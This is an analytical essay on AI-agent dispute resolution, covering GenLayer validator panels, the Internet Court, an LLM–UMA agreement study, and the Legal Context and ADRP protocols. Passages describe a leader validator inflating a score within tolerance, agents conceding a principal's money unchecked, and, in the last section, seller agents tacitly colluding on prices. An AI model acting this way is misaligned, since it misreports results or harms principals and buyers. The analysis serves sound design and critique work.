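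The simplest way is to ask for a structured answer and compare only the parts that decide the case. In the guide's example, the models report on a sports match and must agree on the score and the winner, but their analysis may differ. In the translation dispute, they would have to agree on the field "glossary compulsory: yes or no", whatever their reasons.

Validators can accept numbers that differ slightly. The guide allows prices to differ by 2%, because they may move between one validator's check and the next. Quality scores from 0 to 10 may differ by one point, unless either score is 0, which means rejection and must be matched exactly. For longer answers, a validator's model can compare the two texts under an instruction, for example that the outcome must be the same but the reasoning may differ. Operators can adapt the built-in prompt for this comparison to their own model, so two validators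 may apply different standards to the same pair of answers.

A tolerance gives the leader some power over the result, because the contract receives the leader's score and not an average. Suppose a contract pays the translation company €100 per point of quality. If the leader's model gives the translation 7 and the leader reports 8, every validator whose model gave 7, 8 or 9 will accept it, and the company gets an extra €100. Using the median of the five scores would give the leader much less influence over the result.

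Validators protect the parties only if they do the work themselves. The guide warns against code that only checks the format of the leader's answer, since a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. Yet *Optimistic Democracy* says developers can save on fees by turning off the comparison and trusting the leader alone. Two contracts on the same network can therefore offer very different protection, and an agent has to examine the code to find out which kind it is signing.

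### Appeals and the size of the panel

GenLayer's *Appeals Process* requires anyone who appeals to post a bond. New validators join the original ones and decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a result and the whole group votes on it. Further appeals double the number of validators until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant receives a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond.

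Published accounts of the panel sizes differ. *Optimistic Democracy* gives five members for the first panel, and GenLayer's older page *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* adds that projects can choose a different number. The news article *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* gives eleven for the first appeal, which fits the company's description of doubling the panel and keeping the number odd. If that pattern continues, the panels have 5, 11, 23, 47, 95, 191, 383 and 767 members.

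The next panel would have 1,535 validators, which may explain why the podcast Unchained mentions up to 1,500. But GenLayer's June 2026 staking rules allow at most 1,000 active validators, so an appeal could not reach that panel unless the network raised that limit.

The documentation is also inconsistent about who sits on an appeal. Its overview describes a "fresh, larger validator set", but according to the page on appeals, the original validators stay and new ones join them. The second version is more detailed and matches the company's article, so it is probably right. The difference matters to the losing party. If the original validators don't change their votes, the publisher needs four of the six new votes to win 6–5 after a 3–2 loss, and all six after a 5–0 loss.

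### What a larger jury adds

GenLayer justifies its panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that explains why voting on independent answers helped the groups of agents described earlier.

Suppose each validator is right 80% of the time. The second column of the table assumes that their errors are independent. The third assumes that all the validators get the same one case in ten wrong, for example because they all misread a clause. In the other cases each validator is right about 89% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 80%.

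| Validators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misreading in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% |
| 23 | 99.9% | 90.0% |

With the shared misreading, no panel can be right in more than 90% of cases, and five validators come within a percentage point of that limit. An appeal to eleven would add about one correct verdict per hundred cases and take more than twice the work. These figures treat the panel as a simple vote. GenLayer's validators vote on a leader's proposal and may try several times, so its real figures would differ somewhat.

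An appeal can make a wrong verdict more likely. If a clause misleads most models and each validator has only a 40% chance of reading it correctly, going from five validators to eleven lowers the panel's chance of being right from about 32% to 25%. Such cases are probably more common among appeals than among disputes in general, because a party has more reason to appeal when it believes the first panel misunderstood the contract.

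The network therefore depends on validators whose models make different mistakes. GenLayer says its validators run diverse models, but each operator chooses its own, and the staking rules require a minimum deposit but not a mix of models. If validators using one family of models held 60% of the selection weight, they would form a majority on 68% of panels of five and 75% of panels of eleven. The verdicts of those panels would mostly depend on that model family and its biases.

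### The Internet Court

GenLayer's backers also want to make its panels easy for other companies' agents to use. The Sociable (2026) reports that a consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched the Internet Court on 10 July 2026. Members include 0G Labs, the crypto exchange OKX and Matter Labs, which develops the blockchain technology ZKsync. The wallet MetaMask also supports the project. The article discloses a business link between one of the companies it covers and a party connected to its publisher.

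The Internet Court is an open standard that comes as a "skill", a package of instructions and code that an agent can load. The package connects existing protocols for finding a trading partner, negotiating, writing a contract, paying, doing the work and settling disputes. It has no judges of its own, so before they start work, the agents choose GenLayer, Kleros or UMA to settle any dispute. Kleros and UMA are older systems in which people decide.

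SourcePulse's *internet-court-skill*, a summary of the project's public code from late August 2026, lists 69 protocol packages from 23 owners. It also shows that the code had last changed a month earlier and that nobody had proposed another change in the previous 30 days. This inactivity may only mean that the first version was finished, but it does not suggest heavy use.

The case for the project relies on forecasts and on GenLayer's own figures. The Sociable cites McKinsey's estimate that AI agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer purchases worldwide by 2030, but the estimate does not cover how many disputes those purchases would cause. GenLayer claims in *Optimistic Democracy* that it decides cases in under an hour, usually for less than a dollar, and that a dispute at its competitor UMA can take 98 hours and cost $4,000 to $100,000. The company publishes no measurements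 with these claims.

### A dispute in the test version

An earlier version, Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026), shows in more detail how a case might run. It is a set of instructions for agents from March 2026, for a test network with play money. One agent, party A, creates an agreement that contains a statement, guidelines for the jury and rules on evidence, and deposits the money. The other agent, party B, accepts. When the work is done, each may propose who should get the money. If they agree, the program pays out at once. If they don't, either can start a dispute, and a GenLayer panel decides whether the evidence supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves the question undetermined.

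Suppose the publisher's agent creates the agreement, deposits the equivalent of €1,000 and writes the statement "The translation does not follow the glossary that the order required." The publisher gets its money back if the evidence supports this statement, and the translation company gets paid if the evidence contradicts it. An "undetermined" verdict also returns the money to the publisher, because the program treats it as a win for whoever created the agreement.

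That rule is defensible if the seller ought to prove delivery, but the instructions describe it misleadingly. Their sample jury guidelines define "undetermined" as meaning that neither party prevails, so a validator that chose it as the cautious option would in fact be deciding for party A. The publisher's agent would also have a reason to make the evidence confusing. Splitting the escrow or sending undetermined cases to a person would avoid this.

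Each side may submit evidence only once, so neither agent can sway the jury with repeated objections. But the evidence must be plain text, without files or links, which means the jury can't open the signed order or the translated manual and has to rely on what the agents paste in. If they paste different versions of the order, the jury has no original to compare them with.

The first submission also seems to be readable before the second arrives, because the instructions include a command for reading each side's evidence. The agent that submits second can therefore answer its opponent, who can't reply because the case goes to the jury automatically once both submissions are in. Encrypting both submissions until the deadline, as GenLayer does with votes, would remove that advantage.

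The instructions do little to keep an agent within its mandate. They forbid it to share its wallet key, but don't require it to ask its principal before accepting the other side's proposed outcome, so it can give away the €1,000 with a single command. A company could add its own approval step, such as a human signature for any concession above €100.

### UMA's vote on a suit

GenLayer has no public body of decided cases that could be used to check its accuracy. The nearest evidence comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, and UMA, the system that settles its disputed bets. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) describe UMA's process in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. The outcome stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If it is challenged, the question can go to a vote of UMA token holders, who get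 more votes if they have staked more tokens.

Of the 140,582 Polymarket records that Wen and colleagues downloaded in October 2025, 558 (about 0.4%) showed a dispute, but bets on the disputed markets came to $972 million. Sport accounted for 31.5% of the disputes, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%.

One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some participants called this a suit, while others objected that he had no tie and that the pieces did not match. Trading on the question had exceeded $200 million. Participants proposed and disputed both "yes" and "no" before the token holders settled on "no". Many traders protested that a few large holders controlled the vote and that the interpretation of "suit" was subjective. UMA's co-founder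 Hart Lambur rejected accusations of manipulation.

The dispute over Zelensky's clothing, like the one over whether the glossary was compulsory, was about the meaning of words. Everyone agreed on what he wore, so more evidence would not have ended it. The token holders could also have bet on the result, since anyone can buy the token and place a bet. The operators who choose and run the models on an AI jury might have bets too, even though the models themselves do not.

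### How often AI models agreed with UMA

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models would reach the same outcomes. They gave five models the rules of each of the 259 disputed markets that had a final result. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers counted its majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
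|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The 18-point spread gives a party reason to care which models are on its panel. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o Search Preview repeated its own answers far more often than GPT-4o did, but agreed with UMA less often.

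These results show that a panel gains little from copies of one model. If Qwen Max's mistakes in the three runs had been independent, all three answers would have matched in about 71% of disputes. They matched in 96%, so when the model disagreed with UMA in one run, it usually disagreed in all three.

A panel of different models might do better, depending on how often they make the same mistake. Wen and colleagues report each model's total but not how far the mistakes overlapped. DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude disagreed with UMA's outcome in 27, 28 and 31 disputes respectively. If no two had disagreed with UMA in the same dispute, a majority of the three would have matched it every time. The majority would have matched in about 97% of disputes if the errors were independent, and in only 83% with the worst possible overlap, which is lower than any of the three alone. The researchers also used three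 different models for an easier task, sorting the 558 disputes by topic. All three agreed in 82% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how often they were all wrong.

GenLayer could supply the missing figure by publishing every validator's model and answer. According to its guide, the ledger does not automatically keep the validators' own answers, so outsiders can't easily work out the figure.

### Why agreement with UMA is not accuracy

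The study treats UMA's outcome as the correct one. In the suit market, it would therefore count "no" as correct and "yes" as wrong, although informed people disagreed. If UMA were right in 90% of disputes and a model agreed with it in 90%, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it repeated all of UMA's errors and added its own, to 100%, if it disagreed only where UMA was wrong.

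A high rate of agreement may also be easier to reach than it looks. If UMA settled 80% of these markets as "no", a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. The study doesn't report such a baseline. It describes a typical history of a disputed market as "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved". Nobody challenges the second proposal in that sequence, so some of the 259 markets may have ended without a token vote. Those cases were presumably easier than the ones that went to a vote.

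Later information may have reached the models as well. They searched the live web after the disputes had ended, and the only safeguard Wen and colleagues describe is the instruction in the prompt. A search could turn up the market's page with the final result or a news story about it. The outcome may also have been in some models' training data. Even a search that respected the cut-off could find the market's odds, which show how traders expected the vote to go. The lower scores of the two GPT-4o models suggest that the answers were not readily available, but they don't rule out a leak for the other models. Testing the models on live disputes before each vote would settle the question.

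The same study tested whether models could predict which markets would end in a dispute. After seeing twelve examples, four models read the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would score about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57.0% correct, but it identified only a third of the disputed markets. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54.1%, Qwen Max 47.3% and GPT-4o 40.0%.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules is only a weak signal. But GPT-4o was right on 40% of the 1,098 markets, which is too far below half to be chance. Reversing its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models managed, so the text seems to contain some signal that the models misread. Companies still can't rely on a model to pick out the contracts that need a dispute clause, so it is safer to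 put one in all of them.

Polymarket's questions also differ from most contract disputes because they concern public events, so anyone can look for evidence. In a dispute about a glossary, the evidence is in private documents, and each party chooses which ones to show the jury. Agreement of 89.6% on questions about sport and politics is therefore weak support for using the same models to decide whether a translation company gets paid.

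### Bonds and the price of an appeal

A bond discourages pointless appeals, but it can also discourage good ones. *Appeals Process* sets no amount for GenLayer's bond, but Aragon Court, an older system with human jurors, shows how quickly the cost can rise. According to Aragon's *Appeals*, the appellant had to deposit three times the fees of all the jurors in the new round, and an opponent who wanted to defend the verdict had to deposit twice those fees.

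Suppose the fees are €10 per juror and €1,000 is at stake. The appellant forfeits the whole deposit if the appeal fails, and gets it back along with the €1,000 if it succeeds. The last column shows the chance of winning the appellant needs to break even on average.

| Appeal | Jurors | Deposit | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | €270 | 21% |
| Second | 27 | €810 | 45% |
| Third | 81 | €2,430 | 71% |

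With a 60% chance of winning, the translation company should appeal once or twice but not a third time. A company without €2,430 in cash could not make the third appeal even if it were certain to win. The publisher could exploit this by appealing every verdict it loses until the other side runs out of money. GenLayer reduces this problem by letting anyone post the bond or pay the processing costs, so a lender or trade association could cover them. Tying the bond to the amount in dispute, with a ceiling, would help more.

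### Who chooses the jurors and their models

A validator must stake at least 42,000 GEN and rank among the 1,000 largest by stake. Its chance of being selected is proportional to the square root of its stake, with its own tokens counting 1.5 times as much as those delegated by others. Doubling a stake therefore raises the chance by only 41%. GenLayer says this limits the influence of very large holders.

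The limit on a large holder's weight works only if the holder runs a single validator. A validator with 4.2 million GEN of its own has ten times the weight of one with the minimum. If its owner splits those tokens among a hundred validators with the minimum each, their combined weight is a hundred times that of one such validator. The owner has to run a hundred computers but gets ten times as much weight as with a single validator, unless the network can tell that the hundred validators have the same owner.

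An owner with 30% of the selection weight would control at least three of five seats in about 16% of cases. If the losing party appeals and six new validators join the first five, who vote as before, the owner still has a majority in about 5% of all cases. Appeals therefore offer real protection against a captured panel, but only to parties that notice something is wrong and can pay to appeal.

Honest validators may also have little reason to do careful work. GenLayer's page on penalties lists two offences, missing the deadline for a case and missing the deadline for an appeal, so a validator that uses the cheapest model and votes on time would not be penalised under those rules. Other pages mention penalties for dishonesty or for supporting fraud.

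Kleros is stricter with its human jurors. It draws them at random from people who have deposited its token, and jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit to those in the majority. This encourages jurors to study the case, since the truth is a natural point for strangers to agree on, but it also encourages them to vote for whatever they expect the others to believe. In an AI jury, the same rule would reward operators for choosing the most popular model, which would make shared errors more common.

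Neither party chooses the models on a GenLayer panel or knows beforehand which ones will judge the dispute. This is fairer than using a judge from the company that made one party's agent. If the validators run a real variety of models, individual models' preferences for one family's writing should also partly cancel out. The translation company would probably still want to know, after the verdict, if four of its five jurors had run the same small model. A rule that no model family may hold more than two of the five seats would give both sides some assurance, but the network would need a way to verify which model each operator runs.

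### Recourse after the final vote

GenLayer's *FAQ* describes the network as a first instance that complements the courts rather than replacing them. A higher court can normally overturn a first-instance judgment, but a GenLayer verdict is irreversible once the finality window closes, and the winner can then withdraw the money. A court may still order the winner to pay it back if the loser can identify the company behind the winning agent and sue it in a country that will enforce the order. The court's decision would depend partly on what the parties agreed in their contract.

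Few companies would go to court over €1,000, so the panel's verdict is final in practice. The protections within the procedure therefore matter more than the right to sue. Holding the money for a few weeks after a narrow vote would leave time for a correction, but it would delay payment.

In October 2026, the chief executive of Circle, Jeremy Allaire, described a system that would review disputed work by AI agents and decide whether to release the payment, as EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reports. Circle is the company behind the digital dollar USDC. The system would combine AI jurors or arbitrators with human arbitrators, though Allaire did not describe it as already running. If the models reach a wrong verdict because they share a misreading, a human arbitrator is more likely to catch it than another dozen models.

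## Arbitration agreed in advance: two standards for transactions between agents

GenLayer's panels, like any arbitrators, can bind the publisher and the translation company only if both companies have agreed to be bound. Their agents can't be parties to the arbitration, because American law treats such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law in force in nearly every US state, still lets two programs form a contract, even when no person reviewed the terms. But the contract binds the programs' principals, who are therefore the parties to any dispute about it.

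Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a written agreement to arbitrate is enforceable unless grounds exist that would undo any contract, such as fraud. Companies could sign one after a dispute begins, but by then one of them may benefit from delay and refuse. Two standards from 2026 therefore put the agreement on record before the purchase. The Legal Context Protocol records which terms apply, and the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol sets out a procedure for deciding disputes.

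### A record of the terms

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. Under the protocol, a seller places a small file at a fixed address on its website, where any agent can find it. According to the protocol's *The Standard*, a draft from before the launch, the only required entry in the file is the web address of the seller's terms.

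The most useful option is a hash of the terms, the kind of code that the Wikipedia researchers used to compare versions of a page. The crypto research firm Four Pillars describes how an agent uses it:

1. The seller's request for payment includes the hash.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and stops if the two don't match.
3. The agent saves a copy of the terms and pays.
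4. The seller's receipt repeats the hash.

In a later dispute, either side can recompute the hash from its own copy, so neither has to trust the other's records.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, also from the draft, follows one company's purchasing agent through four levels of protection.

| Level | What the seller adds | Purchase in the example | What the record can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
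| 1 | Address of the terms | One use of an online service, up to $10 | Little beyond the buyer's own copy |
| 2 | Hash | A subscription, up to $5,000 a month | Which text the seller offered |
| 3 | Demand for a signature | A commitment to spend $25,000 a year | That the buyer's key signed that text |
| 4 | Dispute clause, returns process and contacts | A purchase that needs a formal way to complain | Which body decides, and under which rules |

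At level 3, the buyer's policy lets the agent sign alone up to $10,000, so a person has to approve the $25,000 commitment.

### What the record leaves open

The Legal Context Protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable, and it doesn't address a model's mistakes or whether an agent had authority to buy, according to *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the American Arbitration Association's podcast with its president, Bridget McCormack. A payment protocol can supply some of the evidence about authority. In one example from the Legal Context Protocol draft, a record in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows that a user approved certain items for $500, and the hash shows the terms of the sale.

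In the translation dispute, the hash would prove which version of the order both agents had. If the glossary was a separate file, the hash would cover it only if the order contained the glossary's own hash. Even a perfect record of the order wouldn't settle whether the words "attached glossary" meant that the translator had to use it.

Level 1 also has a legal weakness, because it treats the purchase itself as acceptance of the terms, and US courts often refuse to hold people to online terms they had no fair notice of. An agent that downloads and checks the terms has arguably had better notice than a person who never opened them, but courts would still have to accept that what the agent read counts as notice to its principal.

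In the basic version, the seller writes the terms and so proposes who will settle disputes. The buyer's agent can refuse. In the example, its policy is to accept the rules of the AAA and of two competing arbitration bodies. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* also lists escrow, reputation systems and checks before payment as alternatives, but prescribes none of them.

The two organisations behind the standard could gain business from it, since Integra's implementation offers dispute resolution backed by the AAA. But the standard is free to use, and they plan to hand it to a neutral foundation. The Paypers reports that Google, IBM and Circle are among the founding contributors. Four Pillars notes that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which are behind major payment protocols for agents, are not. It discloses that it may have holdings in the projects it covers. Sellers do not have to publish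 the file, and it is useful only in the rare case of a dispute.

### Proof of an action is not proof of satisfaction

The second standard, *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), applies once a party complains. Ben Stone of the company SwarmSync.AI published it as an Internet-Draft in April 2026 and replaced it on 4 September with a revised version that expires on 8 March 2027. No standards group has adopted either version, and the revision is no longer intended to become a formal internet standard.

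The revision's legal claims are also more modest. In April, Stone presented the protocol's arbitration agreement as enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act. Since September, companies using the protocol must not claim that it guarantees a court will order arbitration. Stone also no longer counts the agreement as a core part of AP2, which he does not control.

Stone's central idea is that a reliable log proves only what an agent did. For example, a tamper-evident log can show that the translation company's agent opened the order, downloaded the glossary and sent a file at 14:05, but not that the file was what the publisher had asked for. He therefore divides disputes into two groups.

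| Code decides | Arbitrators decide |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the log, or a signature is invalid | The work fails the agreed quality checks |
| The agent exceeded a limit that a program can check | The criteria are missing, vague or contradictory |
| The agent's authorisation had expired or its principal had withdrawn it | The work is late, although code can decide this if the order sets a deadline |
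| The timestamps are out of order | The work meets the criteria but does not suit the buyer's purpose |
| Independent data contradict the log | |

Each order must contain acceptance criteria that a program can test, so that fewer disputes go to arbitration. For the translation, the parties could agree on a program that checks whether at least 95% of the glossary's terms appear in the right places. If the file passes every check, the dispute ends automatically.

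That rule is hard to reconcile with the last entry in the right-hand column. A translation could use every glossary term correctly and still be unreadable. The publisher should be able to take that complaint to arbitrators, but if all the checks passed, the automatic decision would come first. A seller also has a reason to try to pass the checks rather than serve the buyer's purpose.

Stone says that about 40% of disputes at Kleros arise from unclear specifications, but he does not give the underlying data. He does not promise that code will settle most disputes, and he wants a 90-day trial before any launch. To pass, the system must settle at least 60% of disputes automatically, and arbitrators must miss no more than 5% of their deadlines. There are no published results yet. According to his acknowledgements, the design came from a brainstorming session with a panel of AI agents. One of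 them estimated only a 25% chance that typical orders would contain good enough criteria. That is a guess, but the whole scheme depends on orders containing such criteria.

### A $600 dispute, step by step

The protocol covers only transactions between businesses in the United States, so suppose both companies are American and the translation costs $600. Very simple transactions have no dispute stage. Disputes of up to $1,000 go to AI arbitrators with a four-hour limit, and larger disputes go to human arbitrators with a 24-hour limit.

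1. The translation company's agent delivers the file at 9 a.m. on Monday, which starts a 72-hour window.
2. The publisher's agent notices the wrong terms and sends a flag, a short signed warning that binds nobody.
3. Someone at the publisher, or a representative it authorised in advance, files the dispute by 9 a.m. on Thursday and pays 10% of the price, or $60.
4. A random draw assigns AI arbitrators from an approved list.
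5. Both companies submit evidence, up to 20 files and 10 megabytes in total.
6. The arbitrators release the payment, refund it or split it.
7. The losing side has 12 hours to appeal for one and a half times the original fee, or $90. Five arbitrators from another part of the list then give a final decision.

Only a principal can file, so an agent can't take the third step. This keeps an agent from starting a costly dispute that its principal doesn't want. Unlike Stone's proposal, the earlier and similarly named *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) has agents file disputes themselves. That draft was set to expire in April 2026.

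What happens to the $60 depends on the result:

| Result for the publisher | Refund of the filing fee |
|---|---|
| It wins | $60 |
| It loses but brought new evidence | $30 |
| It loses without new evidence | $0 |
| It withdraws before the evidence stage | $45 |
| It withdraws later | $15 |

The loser pays the arbitrators 2% of the price, or $12. If the publisher loses without new evidence, the dispute costs it $72 in fees. Risking $72 to recover $600 is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above about 11%. The fee is therefore a weak deterrent when the whole price is at stake, especially since Stone sets no rule on whether a buyer that gets a refund must stop using the work.

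The fee is a serious obstacle to smaller claims because it depends on the price of the job, not the amount in dispute. A publisher that wants only $60 off would have to risk $60 to ask for it.

The source of the $12 is also unclear. It should come from the losing party's money in escrow, but the escrow holds only the publisher's $600, and a full win gives all of it to the winner. Taking the $12 from that sum would charge the winner instead of the loser. In Stone's worked example, the two parties' shares add up to the full price, which leaves nothing for the arbitrators.

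### Missed deadlines and silence

Under the April rules, the buyer got its money back if the arbitrators missed their four-hour limit, so the translation company could lose $600 because a server was down. A dishonest buyer would also have a reason to delay the panel, for instance by flooding it with other disputes.

Stone corrected this in September. In his revised draft, a missed deadline must no longer decide a case by default, and he recommends keeping the money in escrow while new arbitrators take over. The companies can still choose another rule in advance. But the draft's summary table still lists a refund to the buyer, so until Stone removes the contradiction, the companies should write their choice into the agreement.

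If nobody at the publisher files within 72 hours, the translation company gets paid. This protects sellers from buyers that accept the work and never reply. But if the file arrives at 6 p.m. on the Friday before a Monday public holiday, the window closes on Monday evening, before anyone is back at work. The publisher's agent may have found the problem within seconds, but its flag doesn't pause the 72-hour deadline.

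A better rule would let a flag extend the window until the end of the next working day. The agent still couldn't start a dispute, and the seller would wait only a little longer. Under the current rules, the publisher can authorise a compliance team or outside lawyer to file on its behalf, but this helps only if they work on holidays.

### Who chooses the arbitrators, and how many must agree

SwarmSync, Stone's own company, compiles the list of arbitrators. Each draw uses a verifiable random function, whose result the parties can't predict but anyone can check afterwards. This prevents either company from picking a friendly arbitrator. As with GenLayer's validators, though, a fair draw doesn't help if most of the arbitrators on the list run on the same model.

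Stone acknowledges this risk and recommends random audits and arbitrators from different operators, jurisdictions and model makers. He postpones a decentralised list to a later version. Each AI arbitrator must also have a credential that describes its model, so a company could find out whether the arbitrator shares a model with the other side's agent. But Stone provides no procedure for objecting to an arbitrator.

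The fee rules create another conflict of interest, because forfeited filing fees may help to fund the arbitrators. If the panel in the $600 case decides that the publisher brought no new evidence, the publisher forfeits $60, five times the arbitrators' own $12. Paying forfeited fees to an unrelated body would remove this conflict.

It is also unclear how many arbitrators make a first ruling. The revised draft gives "3 of 5" for the panel, but it also sets a threshold of four out of five for overriding the log. The rules on appeals describe five arbitrators as an increase from three. The table shows how much the number of arbitrators matters if each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent and only two verdicts are possible.

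| First panel | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three arbitrators, two must agree | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Five arbitrators, three must agree | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Five arbitrators, four must agree | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% |

The strictest rule avoids nearly all wrong verdicts but leaves a quarter of cases undecided. If the parties have agreed that a missed deadline leads to a refund, the buyer might win all of the undecided cases.

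Outsiders couldn't check the vote either. Stone wants anyone to be able to check a ruling from the record, but his published code checks only one arbitrator's signature and credential. It doesn't count votes or confirm that the signer was assigned to the case. The latest valid ruling takes precedence, so a developer who copied the code would have to add both checks to stop another accredited arbitrator from overturning a decision.

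### The hotel in the wrong Portland

Stone's worked example raises a more basic question of fairness. A small business wants its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, Oregon. Because the instructions don't name the state, the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. The AI panel finds the instructions ambiguous and awards $175 to the business and $75 to the hotel's side. The business also loses half of its $25 filing fee because it didn't get a full refund.

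On the facts given, the hotel did nothing wrong. It accepted a booking and held the room, and the misunderstanding was between the business and its own agent. Ordinarily a principal is responsible to the other party for such a mistake and can then complain to whoever supplied the agent. Here the hotel bears 70% of the cost. If arbitrators treat a buyer's private intention as part of the contract, sellers can't rely on what an agent orders.

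The error could also spread to later rulings, because future arbitrators must look up earlier rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain why the new case is different. This requirement should make decisions more consistent. Stone leaves better search tools to the next version.

### Due process, consumer law and the replies

The publisher signs its arbitration agreement when it first deploys the agent, long before it knows what the agent will buy or from whom. One signature could therefore send hundreds of unrelated disputes to a list of arbitrators that another company controls. However, businesses often accept arbitration in framework contracts, and a principal can replace its agreement at any time for future transactions.

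That reply works only if both principals agreed to the same terms. In Stone's design, each principal signs its own agreement, with its own choice of law and rule for missed deadlines. He describes no step for reconciling agreements that differ. Before accepting an order, the agents should compare the agreements and refuse to proceed if they conflict. The Legal Context Protocol could help, since both principals could sign the same hashed text.

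Speed is also a problem for due process. Stone sets no minimum time for evidence and doesn't make clear whether the four hours include it. A translation company might need a day to find the employee who discussed the glossary. The appeal window is tight too, since a ruling at 10 p.m. must be appealed by 10 a.m. There is a strong case for short limits, because a $600 dispute can't cover the cost of weeks of hearings, and a quick, imperfect decision may be better than none. But the parties would lose little from having two working days for evidence while the money stayed in escrow.

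Stone suggests capping each principal's filings at 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days, to stop rich companies from harassing others with disputes. Taken literally, the cap would require a company to make 200 transactions in that period to file a single dispute, which could shut out small companies. A publisher that buys ten translations a month could never file one. The cap needs a minimum allowance of at least a few disputes a year.

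Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a judge can set aside an award for evident partiality or because the arbitrators refused to hear important evidence. But by then the escrow has paid out, and as with GenLayer's verdicts, the sum is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Companies also can't be sure a court would treat a vote by AI models as an arbitral award.

Consumer law gives people rights that a private procedure can't simply remove. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. European Union law treats some clauses that force consumers into arbitration as potentially unfair. Stone excludes consumers and cross-border transactions for now, which avoids the conflict but leaves out much of the shopping that personal agents are supposed to do.

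The Legal Context Protocol has no such limit in its basic standard, so a consumer's agent could accept an arbitration clause just by making a purchase. Its supporters can reply that few people read these clauses today, while an agent can read every one and refuse those its user wouldn't want. That would be an improvement if the agent's default settings favoured the user, but a company that sells both the agent and the goods would have little reason to set them that way.

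### Plans from Circle and other companies

Circle's planned system of AI and human arbitrators would run on the company's Arc blockchain. EconoTimes reports that Jeremy Allaire said in an interview published on 17 October 2026 that the disputes could arise after a person or an agent hires another agent for a task. He also mentioned staking.

The published description leaves out who would choose the human arbitrators and whether they could overrule the AI ones. Under one possible division, from Stone's protocol, AI panels decide disputes over small sums and people decide those over larger ones. People could instead decide only the cases in which the AI arbitrators disagree, but they would then miss errors that all the models share.

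Circle has also planned a checkout demonstration with the company Proof that records a buyer's signed approval before an agent pays. The record could prevent some disputes about an agent's authority and would give arbitrators better evidence in the rest.

In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were jointly drafting protocols to let agents from different makers communicate. The article's summary does not mention disputes. A common message format could still carry the hash of a contract or a flag about faulty work from one company's agent to another's, but the principals would still need to consent to arbitration and choose an arbitrator.

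## Enforced rules in simulated markets: whether agents stay aligned under institutions

Arbitration depends on the consent of the parties, but two agents can settle a dispute at the expense of outsiders who never consented. Collusion between sellers is the best-studied example, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether rules can prevent it.

### How faithful agents can reach a harmful settlement

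The difficulty is one of composition, because agents that each behave well can produce a bad result together:

1. Each agent serves its principal well and stays within its mandate.
2. The agents settle their conflict on terms that both principals prefer to the conflict.
3. The terms also affect people who have no agent in the talks.
4. Nothing in the first two steps protects those people, so the settlement may harm them.

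An agent that ignores what it owes to third parties is arguably not aligned, but it can respect those obligations only if it recognises when a rule applies, and the rule may have gaps. Competition law, for example, generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices but lets them follow each other's prices without an agreement.

Suppose two shops sell similar phone cases, which cost them $2 each, and each shop's agent sets its price daily. A shop sells 20 cases, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. The agents undercut each other until both charge $8, where a further cut would not raise profit. Then one agent raises its price to $11 and the other follows.

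| Prices | Shop 1 earns per day | Shop 2 earns per day | Cases sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $8 | $72 | $72 | 24 |
| Both charge $11 | $81 | $81 | 18 |
| Shop 1 charges $8, shop 2 charges $11 | $90 | $54 | 21 |

Raising the price from $8 to $11 ended the price war, and each shop now earns $9 more a day. Buyers pay $54 more for the 18 cases they still buy, and six sales no longer happen. If only the shops count as parties, then under Hammond and colleagues' definition the $8 price was the conflict, and charging $11 resolved it.

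The agents can keep the truce without exchanging messages. An agent that goes back to $8 gains $9 on the first day. If its rival then charges $8 permanently, the first agent loses $9 on every later day. With a discount factor of *d*, those losses are worth 9*d* / (1 − *d*) dollars today, which is more than $9 when *d* exceeds one half. An agent that values tomorrow's dollar at more than 50 cents today therefore does better by keeping the price high.

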